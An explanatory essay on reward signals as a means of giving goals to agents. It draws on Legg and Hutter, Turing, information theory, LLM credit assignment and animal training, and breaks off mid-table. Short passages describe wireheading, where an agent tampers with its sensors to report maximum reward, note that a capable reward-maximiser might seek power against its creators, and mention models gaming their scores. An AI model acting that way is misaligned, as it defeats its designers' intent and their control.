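# Reward signals as a way of giving goals to agents without language, and their place in definitions of machine intelligence

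## How to give a goal to an agent that has no language

A reward signal is a number that a learner receives repeatedly as it acts, indicating how good its present situation is. Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that uses these signals to train programs, for example to play games or move robot arms. The program tries different actions and shifts its behaviour towards those that brought higher numbers, so the programmer does not write down how to do the task.

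A trainer cannot explain to a dog that it should roll over, but can give it a treat when it does. The dog wants treats, so it learns to roll over without knowing what the trainer plans. The maker of a program that understands no language can likewise reward it for doing what the maker wants. Large language models now take instructions in plain words, but many learning machines do not, and a theory of all possible machines must also cover those that do not understand language.

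In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) wanted to define intelligence in a way that would put people, dogs, flies, robots and chat programs on one scale. Shane Legg was then at the Swiss research institute IDSIA and Marcus Hutter at the Australian National University. Both now work at Google DeepMind and contributed to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues. That paper still places "Universal AI", the theory behind the 2007 definition, at the far end of the continuum of machine intelligence.

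Their informal definition is "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They had published nearly the same sentence two years earlier in *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (Legg and Hutter, 2005). The definition is awkward to apply because an agent must be given a goal before anyone can measure how well it achieves it, and some agents, such as flies, cannot follow instructions.

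### The loop between agent and environment

Legg and Hutter model the situation as two parties that take turns sending each other signals. They mostly use the standard terms of reinforcement learning.

| Term | Meaning | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Anything that receives signals and chooses actions: an animal, a person or a program | $\pi$, the same letter as its policy |
| Environment | Everything the agent interacts with, including whatever produces its rewards | $\mu$ |
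| Action | A signal from the agent to the environment | $a_k$, the action in cycle $k$ |
| Observation | The part of the agent's input that is not reward | $o_k$ |
| Reward | A number that indicates how good the agent's present situation is | $r_k$, between 0 and 1 |
| Policy | The rule by which the agent chooses actions from its history | $\pi(a_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots o_k r_k)$, the probability of $a_k$ given all that came before |
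| Return | The sum of the agent's rewards over time, often with later rewards counting for less | $\sum_i \gamma^i r_i$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 |

The environment goes first, so a run of the loop produces a history $o_1 r_1 a_1 o_2 r_2 a_2 \dots$. Each observation arrives with a reward, and Legg and Hutter call the pair a perception. In one of their illustrations, the agent can receive three perceptions: cold with a reward of 0.0, warm with a reward of 1.0, and hot with a reward of 0.3. The environment, like the agent, is a rule that assigns probabilities to what comes next. Given the history so far, $\mu(o_k r_k \mid o_1 r_1 a_1 \dots a_{k-1})$ is the probability that the next observation and reward are $o_k$ and $r_k$. Both the agent and the environment can work in any way internally. The agent can be a learning algorithm, a program that prints the digits of some constant whatever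 happens, or a person pressing buttons on a keyboard.

The usual convention is that anything an agent cannot change at will belongs to its environment. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning (Sutton and Barto, 2018), therefore counts an animal's muscles, skeleton and sense organs as environment, along with a robot's motors and sensors. Rewards belong to the environment by the same rule. A brain presumably computes its own rewards, but that computation defines the task, so the agent must not be able to alter it at will. The boundary marks the limit of the agent's control, not of its knowledge. An agent can know exactly how its rewards are produced and still find them hard to get, just as a person can understand how a Rubik's cube works and be unable to solve it.

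Legg and Hutter's own example is what they call the Two Coins Game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins. Before the coins settle, the player guesses how many heads will show: none, one or two. After a right guess the player keeps both coins, and after a wrong one gets nothing. The player is the agent. The environment is whatever supplies the coins, tosses them and pays out. An action is a guess (0, 1 or 2), the observation is the number of heads, and the reward is 1 or 0, for the dollar won or not won. With fair coins the environment looks like this:

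| Guess | Reward if no heads (probability 1/4) | Reward if one head (probability 1/2) | Reward if two heads (probability 1/4) | Expected reward per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

Suppose the agent first guesses 0 and one head comes up. It receives the perception (1, 0), meaning one head and no reward. It then guesses 1, two heads come up, and it receives (2, 0). It guesses 1 again, one head comes up, and it receives (1, 1). The agent hasn't been told that this is a guessing game or that it involves coins; it has only its own moves and the pairs that followed them. From enough of these, it can work out that the second number is 1 exactly when the first number matches its last move, and that a move of 1 produces a match more often than 0 or 2.

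The best policy for fair coins is therefore to guess 1 every time, which a very simple agent can do without learning anything. If the coins are biased, the agent may need to learn. When each coin lands heads with probability $p$, a guess of 2 wins with probability $p^2$ and a guess of 1 with probability $2p(1-p)$, so 2 is the better guess when $p$ is above two thirds. By symmetry, 0 is best when $p$ is below one third. At $p = 0.8$, an agent that always guesses 1 wins 32% of its rounds, while an agent that counts heads and switches to 2 wins 64% after the switch.

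### Adding up the rewards

A guess in the Two Coins Game has no effect on later rounds, so the player can simply take the best odds each time. In most tasks, early choices affect later rewards. Legg and Hutter compare two agents. One quickly learns to get a reward of 0.9 in every cycle. The other explores for its first 80 cycles, averaging 0.2, and then gets 1.0 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the first agent has collected about 90 and the second only 36. But the second now gains 0.1 per cycle on the first, so it draws level at cycle 640 and stays ahead after that. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards are given.

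The usual way to settle this is discounting: each further step into the future multiplies the worth of a reward by a fixed factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. Take a reward of 0.7 that lies ten steps away, with $\gamma = 0.95$. Its present worth is $0.7 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 0.42. At a hundred steps it has shrunk to about 0.004. Adding up all future rewards in this way, and averaging over everything that might happen when agent $\pi$ meets environment $\mu$, gives the expected discounted return:

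$$V^{\pi}_{\mu}(\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbf{E}\left[\gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \gamma^3 r_3 + \dots\right]$$

The fraction in front only rescales the total, so an agent with a steady reward of 0.9 scores 0.9. The explorer's score depends heavily on $\gamma$. It is 0.21 at $\gamma = 0.95$, far below the impatient agent's score, and 0.94 at $\gamma = 0.999$. The explorer overtakes the impatient agent at a $\gamma$ of about 0.998. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, interprets $1-\gamma$ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under this interpretation, an agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ behaves as if the interaction had a one-in-twenty chance of ending at every move, so spending 80 moves on exploration would be foolish.

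The discount is thus part of the goal the designer sets. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a designer rewards a robot with 1 for escaping from a maze and with 0 at all other times, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. The designer wanted a quick escape, but the return is 1 whether the robot gets out after ten steps or after ten thousand. A penalty of 1 for every step spent in the maze would fix this, and so would a discount. In an example of Murphy's, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17, so the faster agent receives a slightly higher return.

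In a definition of intelligence, however, any fixed discount factor would build in an arbitrary degree of patience. An agent with $\gamma = 0.95$ does not look much further than $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 20, cycles ahead. Legg and Hutter note that a horizon of 5 is enough for tic-tac-toe but too short for chess, and that for every horizon some task needs a longer one. They consider replacing $\gamma^i$ with weights of $1/i^2$, which make an agent look ahead in proportion to its age, much as people of 40 seldom plan for more than the next 40 years. They eventually drop the weights and admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. One of their sample environments gives a reward of $2^{-k}$ in cycle $k$ whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one, so early successes earn the largest rewards and the total stays within the limit. The expected sum of rewards, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}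 = \mathbf{E}(\sum_i r_i)$, then needs no $\gamma$, and their formula for universal intelligence averages this sum over environments.

### The case for reward in five premises

All of this describes how reward works once an agent has a channel for it. Legg and Hutter explain in a few paragraphs of ordinary prose why one would use reward at all, and we can draw five premises from their explanation.

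1. Nobody can observe intelligence that pursues no goal. A machine might be intelligent in some abstract sense and have nothing it is trying to do, but then its intelligence would have no visible effect and no practical importance.
2. A built-in goal limits each agent to one. A designer can put knowledge of the goal into the agent from the start, but then has an agent for that goal and no other.
3. Language is too much to assume. People tell each other their goals in words, but a general definition cannot demand that every agent understand them, when direct explanation does not get far even with a dog or a cat.
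4. A signal of how good things are has the simplest possible meaning. It needs no vocabulary and no grammar, only an extra channel that carries a number.
5. Since anything may cause the reward, a designer or tester can set any goal this way. The reward may follow a won game or a solved puzzle, and the agent has to find out which.

Legg and Hutter conclude that the way to give an agent a goal is to send it a reward signal to maximise. Testing the agent on a task then only requires specifying an environment that rewards the task. They take this set-up from reinforcement learning, and control engineers know it under other names. They argue that it follows from their informal definition of intelligence and the aim of keeping everything as general as possible. Much of that generality depends on the premise that goals can be expressed as rewards. This premise is close to what Richard Sutton calls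 the reward hypothesis, the claim that every goal comes down to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

Legg and Hutter argue for reward by elimination. They consider two other ways of giving an agent a goal, building it in and explaining it, and find fault with both. They then describe reward as "in some sense, a blend" of the two. This description is in tension with their argument, because it makes reward partly a form of explanation, which they had already ruled out.

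### "Maximise reward" is a built-in goal too

The agent at the end of the argument maximises reward in every environment because its designer made it that way, and no experience will change this. By any ordinary standard, that is a built-in goal. So either the reward-maximiser is as limited as a chess program, or a built-in goal need not limit an agent to one goal and the second premise is false as it stands.

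Legg and Hutter address the difficulty by distinguishing two senses of "goal". In the narrow sense, they grant, every reward-maximising agent has the same fixed goal, which is to get as much reward as possible. In the broad sense, the goal is whatever the agent has to achieve in a given environment to get the reward, so it changes with the environment. A dog in training has the narrow goal of getting more treats, while its broad goal may be to roll over today and to fetch a newspaper next week.

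The Two Coins Game shows this more clearly than the dog example. Suppose whoever runs the game starts giving the coins for wrong guesses instead of right ones. The expected rewards in the table become 0.75, 0.50 and 0.75. Guessing 1, which was the best policy, is now the worst, and a learning agent will gradually move away from it. Although nobody has changed the agent or its narrow goal, it now tries to guess wrong rather than right.

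Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, could not adapt to the reversal just described. One could extend the objection to it, since it also has to do different things against different opponents, and credit it with a single narrow goal (winning) and a great many broad ones. But if its owners began to reward defeats, Deep Blue would keep trying to win, since it has no input through which the change could reach it. Legg and Hutter similarly observe that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until people had reworked it. So the distinction does mark a real difference between agents, and the second premise survives in a weaker form. A built-in goal limits an agent to one goal if the designer specifies all of its content beforehand, whereas the environment supplies part of the content of "maximise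 reward".

Legg and Hutter seem to have grown slightly more careful about this. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) calls the fixed goal "not limiting". Their 2007 version of the passage calls it "not particularly limiting" and adds the remark about a blend.

The repaired second premise is significantly weaker, because reward is not the only goal that leaves a blank to be filled in. Some reinforcement learning agents have a policy that takes the goal as a separate input. Murphy writes such a policy as $\pi(a \mid s, g)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the goal is $g$, where $g$ might be a place in a maze or a numerically encoded sentence that the agent must make true of what its camera shows. Such an agent also has one built-in aim, to reach whatever $g$ stands for, and as many broad goals as there are values of $g$. The second premise therefore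 gives no reason to prefer reward to a goal input. The fourth premise could still favour reward, because a goal input has to describe the goal in some code that the agent can use, while a reward does not describe anything.

The distinction between narrow and broad assumes that someone or something other than the agent decides what earns reward. Legg and Hutter admit that this is a simplification. Strictly speaking, they write, reward is an interpretation of the state of the environment, and the universe itself contains no rewards. In people, this interpretation happens internally. When someone touches a hot stove, their own nervous system produces the pain. Legg and Hutter do not want to give the agent full control of its rewards, since it could then always award itself the maximum, which would make the framework meaningless. In their view, a more accurate model would have a third part, a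 goal system between the agent and the environment that interprets the environment's state and issues the reward. For convenience, they treat this goal system as part of the environment.

That is harmless in a computer game, where the score does come from outside, but less so with animals, or with designs like the one at the start of Murphy's survey, in which the agent works out its own rewards by comparing its internal state with an internal goal. If we count the goal system as part of the dog, the dog comes with a list of things it finds rewarding. The trainer cannot change that list. She can only control access to what is on it, for example by giving the dog meat only when it does the trick. The broad goal is then flexible for as long as somebody controls the dog's access to the meat. If an agent can get the meat by itself, the old premise applies again, and the agent has only its built-in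 goal.

Keeping the reward outside the agent does not settle whose goal the broad goal is. Legg and Hutter say that the environment defines it implicitly, by defining when rewards occur. A dog rewarded for rolling over need not care about rolling over itself. Sutton and Barto say that we have to arrange the rewards so that the agent, in maximising them, also achieves our goals. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Michael Bowling and colleagues, 2022) formally separates the designer, who has preferences based on what she observes, from the agent, which receives a learning signal from her and observes something else. On this description, reward allows a designer to use one agent for many of her goals. Legg and Hutter's 2007 argument does not establish the further claim that the agent itself comes to have many goals. This difference does not affect the agent's test score, but it matters to someone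 who wants to know what the agent will do after the rewards stop.

The designer's goal can also differ from the broad goal. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an agent that receives a reward of 1 for winning at chess and −1 for losing. A moderately intelligent agent tries to win, but a sufficiently intelligent one notices that it could tamper with its sensors so that they always report the maximum reward. On Legg and Hutter's definition, tampering would still serve the agent's broad goal, because that goal is whatever brings reward in the given environment, and here a doctored sensor brings it as reliably as checkmate does. Winning at chess was the designer's intention, which is neither the narrow goal nor the broad one.

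Everitt and Hutter compare this agent with one that has a built-in utility function, a rule that assigns a value to each state of the world itself. Such an agent assigns value to won positions on the board and gains nothing from a false report of one. But someone has to write the function by hand. This is difficult for an aim as vague as making people happy, and more difficult still if the function must refer to the agent's internal states and these are as opaque as those of a neural network. The designer of a reward-maximiser only has to give reward in proportion to how satisfied she is. This is probably the best case for the second premise. Having to write out every new goal in full is a bigger problem with built-in goals than the agent being limited to one.

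Hutter's view of whether the benefit outweighs the drawback has changed. His ideal agent AIXI, a mathematical construction that no computer could run, maximises reward and so has the fixed, narrow goal of the 2007 argument. In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) count this as a limitation, since the original AIXI natively models only decision-makers that maximise an external reward signal. They extend the theory to agents with a much wider class of utility functions, partly because a reward-maximiser this capable would arguably seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they gave it, and partly because safety may require a utility function that the user can specify.

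## How much a reward signal can tell an agent

Legg and Hutter favour reward partly because it is a simple signal. But a single number carries very little information, as Alan Turing pointed out more than fifty years before them.

Turing's report *Intelligent Machinery*, written in 1948 for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, describes a pleasure-pain machine that starts with most of its rules of behaviour missing. When it has no rule for a situation, it picks an action at random and records the choice as a tentative rule. A pain signal from the trainer cancels all the tentative rules, and a pleasure signal makes them permanent.

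Turing (1950) returned to the idea in the paper that introduced his imitation game. He had taught a "child machine" a few things by reward and punishment, but admitted that his method was too unorthodox to count as a real success. He now thought that such signals could be only part of teaching. He argued that if the teacher has no other way to communicate, the amount of information that reaches the pupil is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments. He imagined a child learning the poem "Casabianca" through a game of Twenty Questions in which every "no" is a blow. The first of the poem's 40 lines, "The boy stood on the burning deck", has 27 letters. Picking one letter out of 26 takes just under five yes-or-no questions, so a child who knew nothing about English spelling would need about 130 questions for this line and would receive about 65 blows. Turing concluded that a teacher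 also needs "unemotional" channels of communication.

### A lock with 1,024 codes

Turing's limit allows one bit for each reward or punishment. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. When one answer is likelier than the other, the agent learns less on average. If a reward arrives with probability $p$, the average information in seeing whether it arrives is

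$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This comes to 1 bit when $p$ is a half, 0.47 when it is a tenth and 0.08 when it is a hundredth. When the agent is already certain of the outcome, it comes to nothing.

Suppose a lock opens to only one of the 1,024 possible ten-digit binary codes, and an agent gets a reward only when the lock opens. The first try gives the agent about 0.011 bits of information on average. A failure gives about 0.0014 bits because it rules out only one code, and a success gives the full 10. An agent that never repeats a code needs about 512 tries on average.

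This breaks Turing's limit as literally stated, since the agent has received one reward and learned ten bits. But the agent has also learned from every try that brought no reward, so the limit holds if one counts all the occasions on which a reward could have come. In the "Casabianca" game, the child also learns from each "yes", so the 130 questions, rather than the 65 blows, limit how much the child can learn about the first line.

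Now suppose the agent gets a reward immediately after each correct digit. Each press has an even chance of success, so its result gives the agent one full bit of information. If 0 brings no reward, the digit must be 1, so the agent can learn the whole code in ten presses. With a twenty-digit code, the first agent would need about half a million tries, while this one would need only twenty presses.

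| What the agent receives | Information at first | Effort needed to find the code |
|---|---|---|
| A reward for the full code only | 0.011 bits per try | About 512 tries on average |
| A reward after each try, equal to the number of correct digits | 2.7 bits per try | At most 11 tries, changing one digit at a time |
| A reward after each correct digit | 1 bit per press | Ten presses |
| The sentence "The code is 1011001110" | 10 bits | None |

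The sentence is the quickest by far, but it works only for an agent that already understands it.

### Finding the reward and crediting the right action

Researchers call a reward sparse if it is zero for almost all states and actions, as when the agent is rewarded only for entering the full code, and dense if the agent gets useful feedback at most steps. A sparse reward gives no guidance until the agent first comes across it. The search for it is called exploration. Turing compared two ways to search, one systematic and one random. He preferred the random method for learning machines because he thought many different behaviours would probably satisfy the teacher, so it would not matter much if the machine sometimes tried the same thing twice. Repeated tries do matter with the lock, because only one code opens it. An agent that guesses at random and forgets its guesses needs 1,024 tries on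 average, about twice as many as a systematic one.

Murphy describes a common way to encourage exploration, which is to add a bonus to the reward whenever the agent does something it has rarely tried in the same state. A bonus for untried codes would halve the forgetful agent's search by stopping it from repeating itself. The bonus could not shorten the search further, because it contains no information about which code is correct.

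A designer who knows what progress looks like can make a sparse reward denser, which is known as reward shaping. This can go wrong. In Murphy's example, a football-playing agent that gets extra reward for touching the ball may learn to touch it and let go over and over, instead of trying to win. There is a safe way to do it. The designer gives each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a guess at how promising it is, and adds to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ the amount

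$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Let the potential be 1 when the player touches the ball and 0 otherwise, with $\gamma = 0.9$. Touching the ball then pays 0.9. Letting go costs 1, but one step later, so after discounting it costs 0.9, and the whole cycle earns nothing. In general the extra payments add up to a constant, so the best policy stays the same. But the potentials have to come from somewhere. To reward each digit of the code, a designer has to know the code or build a device that does, and it is much harder to say how promising a half-finished mathematical proof is.

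When a reward comes, the agent has to work out which of its actions earned it, a problem called credit assignment. If the agent enters ten digits and gets a reward of 6, there are 210 possibilities for which six were right. Turing's 1948 machine did not separate good rules from bad ones, since a pain signal cancelled every tentative rule. His 1950 machine credited or blamed whatever had happened shortly before the signal. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) calls this reliance on closeness in time a common assumption and the idea behind temporal-difference learning.

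In temporal-difference learning, the agent estimates the reward still to come from each state. After every step, it moves its estimate for the state it just left towards the reward it received plus its estimate for the state it reached. Suppose only the full code earns a reward and all estimates start at zero. The first success raises only the estimate for the state before the tenth press. The second also raises the estimate for the state before the ninth press, and the first press gets no credit until the tenth success. Crediting the whole sequence as soon as the lock opens would be faster, but in most tasks it would also credit useless and harmful actions that happened to come before a success.

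Large language models have the same problem on a much larger scale. They produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and in much of their training they get one score at the end of each attempt. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, estimates that an attempt takes about 500 tokens for a school maths problem, more than 30,000 for a hard competition problem, and often 100,000 to 500,000 or more when a model works as an agent with tools. GRPO, a widely used training method, takes several attempts at the same problem, compares each score with the group's average, and gives every token in an attempt the same credit. Zhang calls this crude but workable for short attempts. In a long attempt that fails, one wrong tool call at the third turn gets the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

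Zhang lists 56 methods for assigning credit in language models that researchers published between January 2024 and July 2026. *How Much, Then Where* (2026), for example, proposes fixing how much credit each action should get before dividing it among the action's tokens. But no method can succeed on every kind of data because, as Zhang proves, a record of actions and rewards does not always show whether an action helped or harmed. Suppose an agent has two tools and always picks one that works that day, using a cue missing from the record. Every run would succeed whether the first tool works every day and the second only half the time, or the reverse. More of the same data would not show which is true. Someone would have to restore the same situation and try the other tool.

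### Goals in words

Turing's remedy was to use rewards to teach the machine to obey orders in a language. The teacher gives these orders through a separate, "unemotional" channel. Turing expected this to greatly reduce the number of rewards and punishments needed.

Developers of language models have followed roughly this plan, except that their models learn the language before they get any rewards. They first pretrain a model to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text, then train it with reinforcement learning. In Zhang's account, OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern in 2022. Its developers trained a second model on people's preferences between answers and used that model's scores as rewards for the first. Later, developers began to reward models for results that a program can check, such as the right answer to a maths problem, and then for completing long tasks such as browsing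 the web or repairing software.

Someone who uses the finished model types in a goal, and the model pursues it without a reward or any change to its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Legg and Hutter's third premise, that language is too much to assume, therefore no longer holds for the leading AI systems, though it still holds for flies and many simpler machines. In their loop, the instruction is part of the observation, and the model is a policy with a goal input. Rewards in training shape how the model responds to instructions in general, and each instruction supplies a particular goal. The rewards and the instruction can conflict, for instance when a model learns to raise its score in ways that the instruction's writer did not intend.

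Developers can also turn words into rewards, so that the agent in training need not understand language. Murphy describes several such systems. MineCLIP, a model trained on videos and their accompanying text, compares the last few frames of the video game Minecraft with a written goal, such as "shear the sheep to obtain wool", and outputs a reward. In Eureka, a language model writes reward functions as computer code, the system trains an agent with each one, and the language model uses the results to write new ones. A simulated robot hand trained with one of Eureka's reward functions learned to spin a pen.

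A sentence can also describe the reward function itself, which a reward for a single action cannot do. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, simulated an expert who helps a beginner to pick mushrooms. The beginner cannot see how good a mushroom is and has to rely on one remark from the expert. The expert can either name a mushroom to pick (an instruction) or say what a feature such as blueness is worth (a description). She can see the three mushrooms in the first patch but not those in later patches, and she chooses the remark that should bring the beginner the most reward overall. The simulated experts often gave instructions when only the first patch counted, but they gave only descriptions when more than two patches counted.

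The same holds for the lock. After the owner changes the code, "The code is 1011001110" is useless, but "the code is always the owner's house number in binary" still helps. With language, though, the listener has to judge how broadly a remark is meant to apply. In the simulations, some beginners assumed that the expert was thinking further ahead than she was. They drew conclusions that were too general and did worse than beginners who took her literally.

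### Bits per training episode

Modern training runs are large enough to test Turing's argument with actual figures. John Schulman did the calculation in *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 Thinking Machines Lab article about LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves a model's original weights unchanged.

His argument concerns policy-gradient methods, the family to which GRPO belongs. After each episode, meaning one complete attempt at a task, these methods multiply two things. One is the direction in which to change the model so as to make this attempt more likely. The other is the advantage, the amount by which the score beat or missed expectations. The direction depends on the model and on what it did, and not on how the trainer scores it. Everything the update $G$ reveals about the reward function $R$ must therefore come through the advantage. If the advantage can take $B$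 different values, then

$$I(G; R \mid \text{history}) \le H(\text{advantage}) \le \log_2 B$$

where $I$ is the information that $G$ gives about $R$. The limit stays the same however large the model is and however long the attempt.

Schulman estimates that an attempt scored only as a success or failure gives at most one bit of information. One of his own runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 320,000 bits, or 40 kilobytes. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a Chinese model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning, trained on 5.3 million attempts, which would give at most about 0.7 megabytes. Written examples provide information with every token, so an example of a thousand tokens can carry about a thousand times as much as one attempt's reward. Schulman predicted that even the smallest LoRA set-up, which added 3 million parameters to a model of 8 billion,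 could store everything the model learned from the rewards. In his experiments, it did as well as training all the weights. This result fits his estimate but does not prove it, because a small update might be enough for other reasons.

These figures are maximums. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a model that earns no reward at the start learns nothing. The limit may apply only to policy-gradient methods, though, since an agent that also learns to predict its observations can get more out of each episode. Suppose the lock clicks at every correct digit but only opening it earns a reward. An agent that knows from experience what the clicks lead to can learn a new code in ten presses. It uses the clicks, which are observations, to work out how to open the lock, but opening the lock is its goal only because that is rewarded.

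The philosopher Toby Ord compared reinforcement learning with pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). He estimated that for most of pretraining a model can gain about 3 bits of information from each token. In reinforcement learning, it gains less than one bit from an entire attempt at a task. An attempt took more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models of the time, and perhaps a million for tasks that would take a person an hour and a half.

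A success-or-failure reward gives a model a full bit per attempt only if the model succeeds half the time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel splits the efficiency of training into samples per unit of computation, which falls when attempts are long, and bits per sample, which falls when the success rate is low. A model that solves 1% of its problems gets 0.08 bits from an attempt. If the attempt takes 10,000 tokens, that is eight millionths of a bit per token, compared with 3 bits per token in pretraining.

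Ord warned against reading too much into such ratios. A reward for partial success could carry more than one bit, and some bits are worth more than others, since it is nearly always useful to know whether an attempt succeeded but hardly ever useful to know the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website. His best guess was that reinforcement learning greatly improves the skills that developers train but adds little breadth. His follow-up, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, estimated from OpenAI's benchmark results that it typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from letting a model do 100 times as much computation when answering. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replied that the data behind this comparison are thin.

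### What a pretrained model already knows

A reward that carries few bits is a problem only if the agent needs many. Suppose the agent knows that the lock's owner used one of four birthdays as the code. The first try now yields 0.81 bits, over 70 times as much as before, and the agent needs 2.5 tries on average. The lock and the reward are unchanged, but the reward is more informative because the agent has fewer codes to choose from.

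A pretrained language model may be in much the same position, because it has already read about most of the things people could want it to do. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, measured how much information such a model still needs. They define the complexity of a task $T$ at performance $\delta$, given a model with weights $\theta$, as the length of the shortest program that reaches this performance with the model's help:

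$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min\{\text{length}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Before any adaptation, the pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school maths problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the score of the largest model, Olmo3-32B, to 72.2%. The best of the very short programs consisted mostly of a prompt with a few worked examples, sometimes with an explanation of the task, so at this length the most compact way to tell a pretrained model what to do was to put it in words.

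This does not show that a few thousand rewards would achieve the same result, because Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the work of finding it. Similarly, the lock's code is ten bits long whether the agent finds it in ten presses or 512 tries.

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used GRPO, a method that learns from reward, to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on school maths problems. The model has 7.6 billion parameters, but the training could adjust only 13 numbers, which take up 208 bits in total. The trained model solved 91% of the test problems. The run made three passes through 7,500 problems, with four attempts at each, so it could supply up to 90,000 bits of reward, but the 13 numbers could store no more than 208 bits of the result.

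The model's gain on this test is unclear because the article gives its score before training as both 76% and 88.2%. On six harder sets of maths problems, the average score rose from 40.3% to 50.1% when training changed only 13 parameters, and to 55.2% when it could change the whole model. Training 13 parameters therefore produced about two thirds of the gain from training the whole model.

Learning from written solutions worked less well at this size, reaching 83% on the school problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model imitating a solution has to learn all of its wording, including the irrelevant parts, whereas a reward supplies only a few bits, all of them relevant to success. They also suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly had to change its style, for example by writing longer answers. All of their evidence comes from mathematics, and much of it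 from Qwen models, whose pretraining data may have included similar problems. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters to do equally well.

An agent may need more than a few bits to reach top performance. SmolLM3, a pretrained model with 3 billion parameters, reached its best result on the school maths problems only with programs of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. This is an upper limit, because nobody can compute the length of the shortest program, and a much shorter one may exist. If none does, rewards that carry at most one bit per episode would take at least 50 billion episodes to supply the information. After its developers trained the model further, on data that included practice problems for this test, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved its results.

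Prior knowledge reduces the number of bits an agent needs from rewards only when the right answer is among the candidates. If none of the four birthdays opens the lock, the agent still has 1,020 codes to try, and each reward gives it as little information as at the start.

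## What animal training shows about reward

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, began the experimental study of reward in the 1890s with hungry cats. He shut each cat in a small box and left food outside where it could see it. The box opened when the cat did one simple thing, such as clawing at a wire loop or turning a wooden button. A young cat in its first box would usually squeeze, bite and claw at everything until it happened to hit the mechanism. Thorndike let it eat, then put it back and timed it again. One cat took 160 seconds to escape the loop box the first time, then 30, 90, 60 and 15 seconds on the next four trials, and 7 seconds on its 24th and last. Some mechanisms were much harder, and five of the eight cats that tried a thumb latch never learned to open it.

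Thorndike explained the falling times by the law of effect. When an animal's response to a situation brings satisfaction at once or soon afterwards, the response becomes more firmly connected with that situation, so the animal is more likely to repeat it there. Discomfort weakens the connection, and stronger satisfaction or discomfort has a larger effect. Thorndike thought that repetition also strengthened connections, but that it could not explain the cats' progress by itself. A cat makes many useless movements for each useful one, so repetition alone would make the useless ones habitual.

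Thorndike defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to bring about, and he admitted that only observation can show what satisfies a given animal. His law of effect is still testable rather than circular, because a food that strengthens one response should strengthen others too. But a trainer has to find out what her dog likes before she can reward it, whereas the programmer of an artificial agent decides which numbers count as good.

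*Thorndike's Law 2.0*, an article on the brain chemical dopamine, separates what an animal learns in Thorndike's theory from why it learns it. The animal learns a link between a situation and an action because a good outcome strengthens that link, but the outcome itself is not part of what it learns. As the psychologist Eliot Hearst explains, Thorndike's animals came, loosely speaking, to feel like making a certain movement in a certain place, without coming to expect anything. If this is right, a cat that claws at the loop has a habit but no goal, and a dog trainer teaches her dog a routine without giving it a goal.

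### Teaching a dog to roll over

Thorndike had to wait for his cats to find the right movement by accident, which could take a very long time with a trick as elaborate as rolling over. The psychologist B. F. Skinner had a faster method, which he called shaping. The trainer first rewards anything that slightly resembles the trick, then only closer and closer approximations. In Macmillan's textbook chapter *Skinner's Experiments*, a rat gets food for approaching a bar, then only for coming closer, and finally only for touching it. Rosales-Ruiz (2007), in *Teaching Dogs the Clicker Way*, sees shaping as what distinguishes Skinner's approach from theories of learning by trial and error.

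The trainer also has to give the reward at the right moment. Thorndike expected that a cat would almost certainly never learn to open a box if the door opened 500 seconds after the right movement, and he thought that a delay of even ten or twenty seconds made a punishment nearly useless. A treat takes a few seconds to reach a dog, and a dog that sat down may have stood up again by then. In 1951 Skinner therefore recommended a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that the animal has learned to associate with food. He suggested a sharp noise, such as the click of a toy cricket, and advised against a whistle because the trainer has to draw breath before blowing it.

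A trainer with a clicker could teach a dog to roll over like this:

| Stage | What earns a click and a treat |
|---|---|
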